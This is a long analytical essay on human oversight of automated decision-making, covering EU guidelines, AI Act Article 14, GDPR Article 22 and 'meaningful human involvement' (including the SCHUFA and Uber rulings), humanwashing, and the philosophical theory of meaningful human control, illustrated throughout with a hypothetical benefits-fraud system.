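The oversight requirement in the guidelines covers more than a system's outputs, so the argument's premise is false. Human-in-the-loop oversight acts on outputs, but human-on-the-loop oversight also covers the system's design, and human-in-command oversight includes the choice not to use the system. The impact assessment can also stop a project before development begins. A welfare director who followed the guidelines conscientiously could end up abandoning the fraud system.

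Critics still have a weaker objection. The expert group offered the three forms as alternatives, so a deployer can choose human-in-the-loop and do nothing more. The group also did not specify who should be in command. In a welfare office, the managers who bought the system will probably be in command, and they may have bought it to save money. Access Now's red lines would take the choice away from them in some areas.

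The objection has more force against the law. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) considers a regulator who wants a person to check the results of police face recognition. The checker might catch false matches, including the disproportionate number that affect women and people of colour, but would not make the police more accountable or limit the power the technology gives them. Crootof and colleagues think critics could plausibly call such a measure "ethics washing".

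Article 14's rule that two people must verify a biometric match has the same limit. They can verify every match correctly without considering whether the police should have scanned the crowd. The AI Act addresses that question in its list of prohibited practices and, for some deployers, in the impact assessment under Article 27. The premise is therefore a fairly good description of Article 14 but a rather poor one of the Act as a whole.

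### Contest and redress under other headings

The guidelines do cover contesting a decision under fairness, and redress under accountability. Their defenders usually reply that the expert group presented the seven requirements as equally important and mutually supporting. This is a good answer for an office that implements all seven, because a claimant who can get a wrong suspension reversed has no reason to care which requirement the appeal came under.

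The separation starts to matter when someone takes one requirement out of the set, as lawmakers did with oversight. The Act has no parallel to Article 14 requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that decision subjects can contest the results. Remedies come from other parts of the Act and from other laws.

Under the GDPR, adding human review can even remove the right to contest a decision, because Article 22 grants that right only for solely automated decisions. If the welfare office adds a reviewer whose involvement is substantial enough, the decision falls outside Article 22 and the claimant loses that right, though national law may still allow an appeal.

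Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that the operator is not the only person whose agency matters. Notice, reasons, challenge and redress therefore belong, in his view, in the same system as monitoring and intervention, although they answer a different question. Tom Crick advises a British government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity.

Joining them also has a practical benefit. In the benefits case, a claimant can see at once that the office has counted a namesake's wages, even when the caseworker cannot. The office also learns from every successful challenge about an error that its reviewer missed. It loses this information if a separate department handles complaints and never passes the results back.

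### Presence without effect

The expert group did not treat the presence of a human overseer as enough. Its rule that weaker oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance only makes sense if oversight can be better or worse. The fairest criticism of the text is that the group stated what oversight is for but gave no measure of success, so a deployer cannot tell how good oversight has to be.

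Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it did not require organisations using a system to train their overseers or give them authority. Nobody was really responsible for the person and the machine together, because the draft split duties between those who built a system and those who used it. Article 26 of the final Act partly meets this criticism by giving deployers, the organisations using a system, duties of this kind. Lawmakers also dropped the requirement that overseers "fully understand" the system, which Crootof and colleagues had feared might overload people or set them up for blame. Corrêa and colleagues still find gaps in the final Act. It has no provisions on organisational oversight or on how long human oversight should last, and they are dissatisfied with how it divides the work between providers and deployers.

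The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also rejects the idea that a human's presence is enough. Crick quotes its September 2026 report, which calls for reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that human involvement under the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, may provide only the appearance of oversight. Levitina sees a risk of "compliance washing", where an organisation puts formal compliance ahead of protecting people. Crafa and Scantamburlo find it paradoxical that organisations involve people for their discretion but then define oversight as a fixed procedure, much like an algorithm. To address this, they propose the "moral exercise",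 a structured discussion in which people reflect on the risks of a particular system and listen to one another. In 2024 they piloted it with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students as an initial test of whether it was workable.

A Michigan case recounted by Crootof and colleagues shows that decisions can often be wrong even when a person takes part in them. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong, though the reviewers may not have caused the whole improvement, since the cases they reviewed may have differed from the others. After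 a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud. If those people do no better than the earlier reviewers, more than 40% of findings will still be wrong.

### The roles of a human in the loop

The expert group wanted oversight to protect autonomy as well as prevent harm, so the premise that the human is there only to correct errors is false of the guidelines. The premise is more accurate for the AI Act. Corrêa and colleagues point out that Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks and does not mention autonomy. But the fundamental rights that this oversight is meant to protect include more than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues take the similar wording of the 2021 draft to mean that oversight should both correct errors and protect dignity.

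Corrêa and colleagues identify three purposes in the literature: to reduce error and bias, to make sure a person bears responsibility, and to bring in empathy. To illustrate empathy, they imagine a teacher who extends a failing student's deadlines after learning that the student has to care for siblings. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these purposes.

Crootof and colleagues offer a longer list of nine roles, which they call illustrative, and one person can have several at once. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in a single, particular decision. The table applies their list to the benefits case.

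| Role | What the person is there to do | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adjust for individual circumstances | Clear a claimant whom the system confused with a namesake |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt suspensions when a faulty update flags everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more acceptable | Explain to a claimant why the money stopped |
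| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Hear the claimant's own account |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility or liability | Sign the suspension and answer for it |
| Stand-in | Demonstrate that somebody has done something about the risks | Appear in the office's reply to a journalist |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Delay each suspension until a person has opened the file |
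| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Hold a post that a union has defended |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Enter claimants' answers and read out the result |

Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but need not be able to change them. Someone who is there to take the blame may need no power at all. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who bears responsibility without having had any real influence. If the welfare office does not say which role it has in mind, nobody can tell whether four minutes per flag and an override button are suitable for it.

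The dignitary role is the most disputed. The strong form of the argument is that a decision about a person is more humane simply because another human takes part. The law professor Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, is that the human does something useful for the person affected, such as considering their circumstances or letting them contest the decision. On that version, a caseworker who only reads files and never speaks to the claimant does little for the claimant's dignity.

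Roles can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues imagine a sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending more accurately than a judge, which they consider a very large "if". Dignity and the need to give reasons might still favour leaving a central role to the judge, despite some loss of accuracy. Job protection can conflict with safety if a rule keeps doctors in the loop and they injure more patients than the system would have alone. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals can present job protection as error correction. Policymakers may then overlook the option of reducing errors by demanding a better algorithm.

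Holding people accountable for decisions can also discourage them from correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs. Appriss, which makes one such algorithm, NarxCare, insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. Researchers worry that NarxCare wrongly flags cancer patients as "doctor-shoppers", people who collect prescriptions from several doctors. But a doctor who overrules a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing, and so has a strong personal reason not to correct such mistakes.

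A smaller conflict could arise in the benefits case if the caseworker also had to write each claimant an explanation. If this took two of the four minutes, the caseworker would have half as long to find errors. Claimants might still have more confidence in the decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study that found people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and they infer that a human could make a decision look more legitimate even when the reasons given are poor.

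The guidelines therefore allow for several purposes. Their weakness, which the AI Act shares, is that they do not help a deployer choose among them. Crootof and colleagues describe a common mistake that results, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers see something an algorithm does badly, add a human who is supposed to do it well, and forget that the combination creates problems of its own.

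### How far each premise holds

| Premise | 2019 guidelines | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control for decision subjects | Partly true | True of Article 14; the GDPR gives some rights | True for Polish job seekers, who could not challenge their profiles |
| Control over outputs only | False | Mostly true of Article 14, not of the whole AI Act | True of most front-line reviewers |
| Control separate from contest and redress | True, but harmless if a deployer meets all seven requirements | True of Article 14; human review can displace the GDPR right | True where complaints never reach the people who run the system |
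| Presence is enough | Not stated, but no standard excludes it | False on paper, though no law sets a pass mark | Often true |
| Correction is the only purpose | False | Partly true | False: people serve many purposes, often unstated |

The argument is therefore weakest against the guidelines themselves, where a careful reader can find an answer to most of it, though often in a qualified phrase or under another requirement. It is stronger against Article 14, where lawmakers turned one part of a larger set into a separate duty. Against practice, its strongest premise is the one about presence, and a broader text would not by itself have prevented the problem that premise describes.

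### Narrowness and enforcement

Defenders can also concede that the requirement is narrow and argue that this makes it enforceable. An inspector can check whether a reviewer exists, has been trained and can stop the system. The evidence gives this reply some support. Kowald and colleagues suggest evaluating AI literacy with competency tests and oversight by observing whether people really take part. They consider human agency probably the hardest of the three to verify. It may be easier to notice that a system restricts agency than to prove that agency exists. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the EDPS's checklist on human intervention to companies that want to know whether their oversight can work.

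But Koulu's warning applies here too, because an inspector may check the procedure and miss its effect. Crootof and colleagues doubt that anyone can properly verify that a human in the loop protects fundamental rights when the goals are so vague. They ask, for example, how one reviewer's idea of fairness could make a decision legitimate when others would define fairness differently.

The reply also fails to justify leaving out contest and redress, which are at least as easy to audit as review. For the 500 suspensions in the benefits case, an inspector could count the letters that mentioned the system and explained how to object, the objections received, the days the office took to answer and the decisions it changed. By contrast, the office would have to plant test files to measure how well the caseworker finds errors. The difficulty of auditing is a better reason for caution about agency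 and dignity, which have no agreed measure.

Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators require those who design or use a system to declare what the human is there to do. This would allow for several purposes and still give regulators something definite to check. A well-defended declaration could earn lighter scrutiny, while a refusal or an inaccurate answer could lead to fines. An office that named error correction would have to show how many errors its caseworkers catch, and one that named explanation would have to show that claimants understand the reasons for decisions. Organisations would have little trouble declaring either purpose, but Crootof and colleagues suspect that they would be much less willing to admit that a reviewer is there to take the blame.

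## Meaningful human involvement: the legal test for a decision that is not fully automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people special protection against decisions that a computer makes alone. This protection ends once a person contributes substantially enough to the decision, which lawyers call meaningful human involvement. Crootof and colleagues would like deployers to have to declare what their reviewers are for, but European law does not require this.

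### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met. There must be a decision about a person. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone). It must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Suspending a benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation's recitals also give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by Article 22.

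The EU Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. A deployer may decide by computer alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A welfare office would normally need a law that authorises its system, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who depend on the office for their rent cannot freely refuse consent.

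In joint guidelines, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a deployer escape Article 22 by having someone click "confirm". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the guidelines: a deployer "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and a token gesture is not enough. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

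### A threshold and a continuing duty

The law treats meaningful involvement and human oversight differently, although one caseworker may provide both. Involvement is a threshold test. A court or regulator examines how a decision was made, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies unless it finds that a person took a substantial part in the decision. Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act covers the whole system for as long as it is in use, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

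The benefits office could oversee its system well without meaningful human involvement in individual decisions, or the reverse. Suppose its analysts watch the error rates, plant test files and have the developers repair faults, but payments stop automatically whenever the system raises a flag. Despite this good oversight, the office still makes 500 solely automated decisions a month. If a caseworker instead investigates every flag from scratch before any payment stops, but nobody counts the errors or reports them to the developers, every decision has meaningful human involvement but the office oversees the system poorly.

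### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In Germany, a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method, but withheld the weight it gave to each factor, saying this was a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

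The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that treating only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The lender would have to account for a calculation it could not explain, and the agency that made the calculation would have no duties under Article 22.

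After SCHUFA, a deployer cannot claim that a decision is not fully automated merely because a person takes the last step. Under the court's reasoning, the profiles of Polish job seekers would probably have counted as decisions, since clerks overrode fewer than 1 in 100.

The court did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The answer depends on whether the score caused the result. A high rate of agreement does not prove that it did, because a lender's staff may agree with an accurate score after examining each file independently. A lender could test for causation by giving its staff copies of the same loan files with different scores. If most refusals turned into approvals when the score rose, the staff would be drawing strongly on it.

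### Uber's driver suspensions

Uber has faced the question of human involvement twice in the Netherlands. In the first case, drivers went to court over their permanent deactivation for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

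The second case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers to France's data protection authority, the CNIL. Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator investigated, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the main finding was that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts without any human intervention, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The effect on drivers was significant because they cannot earn money through a blocked account.

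According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the events took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud when, for example, they classified a route as a needless detour to raise the fare. Uber rejects the decision and has said it will appeal. It maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also considers the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, and Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of appeals.

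Uber and the regulator disagree about the facts of the permanent deactivations. Uber's reported defence of the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud concerns how long they lasted. If the decision survives the appeal, even a short loss of income can be a significant effect, and a later review does not change how the suspension was made. At the benefits office, if payments stopped as soon as the system raised a flag and the caseworker opened the file a week later, each suspension would be solely automated, however careful the caseworker was. The office could avoid this by continuing to pay all 500 claimants until someone has checked their files.

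### The tests that regulators apply

The Dutch regulator found no human involvement in the suspensions, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. It had addressed that question in March 2025, in the consultation draft of its guidance. The draft groups the elements of meaningful intervention under four headings (human, technology and design, process, and governance), and the regulator warns against using it as a checklist. Effective oversight needs many of the same elements, such as time, training and authority.

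According to the draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge whether facts outside the algorithm's data are relevant. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like fraud, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing error. An address field may be empty because the person lives at a protected address. A warehouse worker whom the algorithm marks as an underperformer for clocking in late may have been at the dentist.

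Reviewers may also defer to a score because it is easier to defend than an impression. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership, then begins to doubt this because an algorithm gave the candidate's cover letter a 9. In another, an insurance claims firm tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. These reviewers have the formal power to disagree, but their employer has largely determined how they will use it. The regulator does not want reviewers to have unlimited discretion either, since asking people for more information can itself be intrusive.

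A benefits decision would fail this test if the caseworker saw only a fraud score. It would be much more likely to pass if the caseworker could open the tax record, telephone the claimant and keep the payment going while checking.

The United Kingdom wrote the test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, other significant decisions may be solely automated if the deployer informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D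 allows ministers to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could raise or lower the threshold without a new act.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes evidence of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of people who do not know that AI is affecting them. Crick quotes the committee's call for reviewers with independent views. This standard is stricter than "meaningful" alone, because a trained reviewer with full authority may still be anchored by the system's score.

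California's privacy regulations give the most concrete definition of human involvement. Businesses that use technology to make significant decisions without it, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must comply with the regulations' rules on automated decisions from January 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In 2026, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers.

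| Rules | When a person's part is enough | What follows if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 and its guidelines | The person can change the decision, is competent to do so and considers all relevant data | A prohibition, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent provides an exception |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D | The involvement is "meaningful", taking account of the part played by profiling | Permission with safeguards, and tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data |
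| California: privacy regulations | The person understands the output, reviews it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Duties to notify people, give them access to information and, with exceptions, let them opt out |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A caseworker who overrides 30% of the wrong flags and one who overrides 5% could both pass the test if they work under the same conditions and follow the same steps.

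### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make the same decision.

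Under the current guidelines, full automation is not "necessary" if the deployer has an equally effective but less intrusive method, so the exception does not apply. A lender that receives 50 applications a day and has staff who could read them would struggle to justify full automation. Under the Commission's proposal, the availability of staff would no longer count against the lender, though applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The change would do little for a welfare office, which depends on a different exception, for decisions that a law authorises. It also would not change the meaning of "solely", so regulators would still have to distinguish real from token involvement.

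The digital-rights network EDRi opposed the rewriting. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi welcomed an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, because it deleted both the amendment to Article 22 and the recital that explained it. The recital later returned in a different form in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June. It now refers to the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it also includes the Commission's point that a human's ability to make a decision does not rule out automating it under a contract. A recital does not change an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so this wording could loosen the contract exception even if Article 22 stayed as it is. The Council presidency's list of its main GDPR changes, published in *Omnibus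 VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026) on 11 June, includes nothing on automated decisions.

The member states settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers the agreement on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. This is weak evidence that the Council rejected the looser reading of "necessary", since a news report could easily omit a reworded recital. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the two can start only then, and Article 22 remains in force unchanged in the meantime.

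### Why want a human if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Suppose caseworkers without a computer would wrongly suspend 150 claimants a month, while the system would wrongly suspend 100. If only accuracy mattered, the office should let the system decide. Article 22 would still prohibit this without a legal basis, so its defenders need a reason that does not depend on people making fewer mistakes.

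Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020) gives individual justice as a reason for human involvement. Individual justice requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, not by generalising from other cases. A statistical model necessarily generalises. If most claimants who received an unexplained €3,000 turned out to have undeclared work, the system will flag a claimant whose relatives sent that sum to pay for a funeral. The flag may be a reasonable estimate for people with similar records, but it is wrong about this claimant, and the data does not include the reason for the payment. Adding more variables makes the comparison group smaller, but the model still treats the claimant as a member of a group. The Dutch Data Protection Authority draws on Binns when it describes Article 22 as implying a division of labour, in which algorithms reflect general patterns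 and people attend to individual circumstances.

One objection is that people generalise too. A caseworker's feeling that a claimant is "the type" may be a worse generalisation than the system's, and harder to detect. The 50 additional people whom the caseworkers would wrongly suspend also have a claim to justice, and it is little comfort to them that someone considered their circumstances and got them wrong. Having caseworkers review the system's decisions may not help either. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI lost performance where the AI was better than the people alone, and gained where it was not. A deployer may therefore lose more accuracy by adding a reviewer as the system becomes more accurate.

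The argument for human involvement based on individual justice depends largely on whether relevant facts lie outside the data. The Dutch regulator suggests that an algorithm is well suited to checking whether a job applicant has the required years of experience, while judging the writing in a cover letter generally takes a person. Individual justice is therefore a good reason to involve a caseworker who can learn about the funeral, but not one who only rereads the bank record that the system used.

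The argument from dignity is separate because it applies even when the decision is correct. On this view, nobody should lose their income unless another person has considered whether they should. After the Uber decision, Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so great. But if human decisions are less accurate, giving every claimant a human decision-maker means that some lose money they were owed, and many might prefer a correct payment. A right to human intervention on request reduces this conflict by letting those who want a human decision ask for one, but only if people know about the right and can use it quickly enough to avoid missing a rent payment.

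### Nominal humans

Any threshold gives deployers a reason to aim for whichever side is more convenient. In the benefits case, glancing at each flag for ten seconds would take the caseworker under an hour and a half a month, against about 33 hours now. Spending 20 minutes on each, enough for a telephone call and a look at the original records, would take 167 hours, or roughly one full-time post. If the ten-second glance were enough to take the decisions outside Article 22, the office could avoid having to find a legal basis and explain the system's logic, while spending almost no staff time on review.

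Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of the label "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They trace part of the label's appeal to two meanings of "in the loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. In an engineer's control loop, sensors send information and instructions go back to change what the machine does. A caseworker who receives a copy of every flag is in the loop only in the first sense, but the label suggests that they can also change what the system does.

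Their evidence that the law gives companies an incentive to claim human involvement comes mainly from the EU's AI Liability Directive, a proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn. It excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues see a similar problem in the GDPR, but they overstate it when they ask what people will know about decisions that involve a human "and hence don't have any GDPR protection". A claimant whose case a person has reviewed can still request a copy of their data and have errors corrected, and the office still has to process the data fairly and lawfully. The claimant loses the protections specific to solely automated decisions, including the right to contest them.

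A nominal reviewer does not take a decision outside Article 22, because token involvement does not count, so the office would be relying on nobody finding out. Claimants cannot see how long a caseworker spent on their file, and six years passed between the complaint against Uber and the fine. The size of the fine may deter others, but the regulator imposed it for having no reviewers, which is easier to prove than having inadequate ones. The Amsterdam judgment is better evidence that token review can fail in court. The SCHUFA ruling makes token review less useful to companies that produce scores, because the formal involvement of someone at the lender no longer protects them. The number of deployers that rely on token review is unknown. Wilson and colleagues offer an argument but do not count cases, and they propose surveys and workplace studies to find out what the people described as "in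 the loop" really do.

Article 22 also gives an honest deployer no reason to improve a review that is already just good enough, because the article either applies or does not, even though the quality of review varies by degrees. Lawmakers could remove this threshold by giving people the same protections whenever a system substantially influences a decision. The AI Act's duty to inform people already works this way. But a deployer would then owe claimants the same formalities whether or not it employed careful reviewers, and might employ fewer of them. This matters less for high-risk systems, since the AI Act will require human oversight of them in any case.

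## Meaningful human control: systems that respond to human reasons

Whether Article 22 protects a claimant depends on how much a person contributed to the decision. Philosophers writing about meaningful human control start from the system's behaviour instead. On the most influential account, people control a system only if it responds to the reasons that ought to guide it. Having a human reviewer does not guarantee this and is not always necessary.

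The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In March 2013 the British government promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 note on military doctrine had held that a drone could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors if its software properly applied the laws of war. The British campaign group Article 36 saw a contradiction. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Operators would need adequate information about the target and its surroundings, start the attack by a positive action and answer for the outcome. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. As the phrase spread, people dropped the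 words "over individual attacks" and began to mean different things by it, according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The phrase is still in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross statement of 18 November, urges states to preserve such control over the use of force. That week the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

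### Guidance control

Article 36 listed requirements but offered no theory of what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and meant it to cover self-driving cars and automated decision-making as well as weapons.

This account of meaningful human control starts with the question of when people control their own actions. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered it with the idea of guidance control. They are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary physical and psychological causes. In their view, control depends on the kind of process that leads to the action, and that process must meet two conditions.

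The process must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person acting through it must recognise strong reasons to act differently and act on them. Suppose someone with severe agoraphobia sees an injured stranger in the street and accepts that they ought to help, but cannot leave the house. The fear that keeps them indoors is their own, but good reasons make no difference to what they do, so they lack guidance control.

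The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin for the result. A victim of brainwashing, by contrast, may respond to reasons very well, but through a process that somebody else put in place.

To apply these conditions to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the view that a person's thinking can extend into the tools they use. If a welfare office acts through a scoring system, the software, screens, office rules and caseworker are all part of the process that leads to a suspension, and one can examine that whole process as Fischer and Ravizza examined a mind. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes tracing, which requires that outcomes lead back to at least one person who understands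 the system and their own responsibility for it.

### The tracking condition

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracking is a necessary condition of meaningful human control. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many models, devices or layers of software separate a person from the final effect. A system can be responsive in this sense without understanding anything. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, tracks the temperature because it would stand higher if the room were warmer and lower if it were colder.

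The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person knows that something is so if it is true, they believe it, and two further conditions hold:

- if it were false, they would not believe it;
- if it were true, they would believe it.

Suppose a tennis fan is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. The fan comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has interrupted play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Federer later wins this year's final too. The fan's belief is true and based on good evidence, but it is not knowledge because it does not track the result. The fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

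A system under meaningful human control has to track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons. The benefits system fails to track the facts when it flags a claimant because of a namesake's wages, since it would raise the same flag whether or not the claimant had worked. It could also track the facts but not the reasons. Suppose it finds, correctly, that a claimant forgot to declare €40, and the office stops the whole payment although the claimant will be evicted without it. The threat of eviction is a strong reason against stopping the payment, but it has no effect on the decision.

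A system can have a good record of accuracy without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, seemingly without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud system could have a similar fault if most past fraud cases came from one district because inspectors had mainly looked there. To find the fault, someone has to change the relevant feature and see whether the output changes.

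Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect tracking. They accept probabilistic systems, with the required reliability set according to each system's purpose. They expect a care robot to respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot. A system that is wrong about one flag in five might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a letter asking for a payslip, but it is much harder to defend if a flag stops someone's income.

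### Why control does not need someone at the controls

Tracking can hold when nobody is supervising the system. Suppose parliament decides that no household with children may lose its benefit before a hearing, and developers build this rule into the software. When the system finds a discrepancy in a claim from a household with children, it keeps paying the benefit and books a hearing. Parliament's reason determines this outcome even though no official has looked at the case. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about systems with no person in the loop. It distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems onto which users offload it, and argues that the first kind remains under meaningful human control.

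This departs from Article 36, which wanted a person to start every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how a person operating a system may still lack control over it. They quote Horowitz and Scharre's example of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The caseworker who sees only a fraud score is in a similar position. Even an operator with enough information and time may misjudge what the system can do, or may be able to influence only a part of the process that matters little morally.

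A deployer could misuse the argument to get rid of its reviewers. In the military debate, Mark Roorda had argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself, because the procedures restrict a weapon to circumstances in which it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They conclude that current weapons would not be under meaningful human control if left to start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. By the same reasoning, a welfare office that wants to remove its caseworker needs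 evidence that the system responds to the right reasons without human help.

### From immediate intentions to distant values

A system's action may respond to many reasons at once. A car turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, but also to go home, sleep well and do a good job the next day. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later ordered such reasons on a "proximity scale", which Kozlovski (2025) describes and criticises in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The scale runs from proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, to distal ones, such as a plan for the evening. Distal reasons are usually more complex and further in time from the system's action, and the laws and values of a society are even more distal. The scale therefore also shows who might control a system, since drivers mostly supply the proximal reasons and legislators the distal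 ones.

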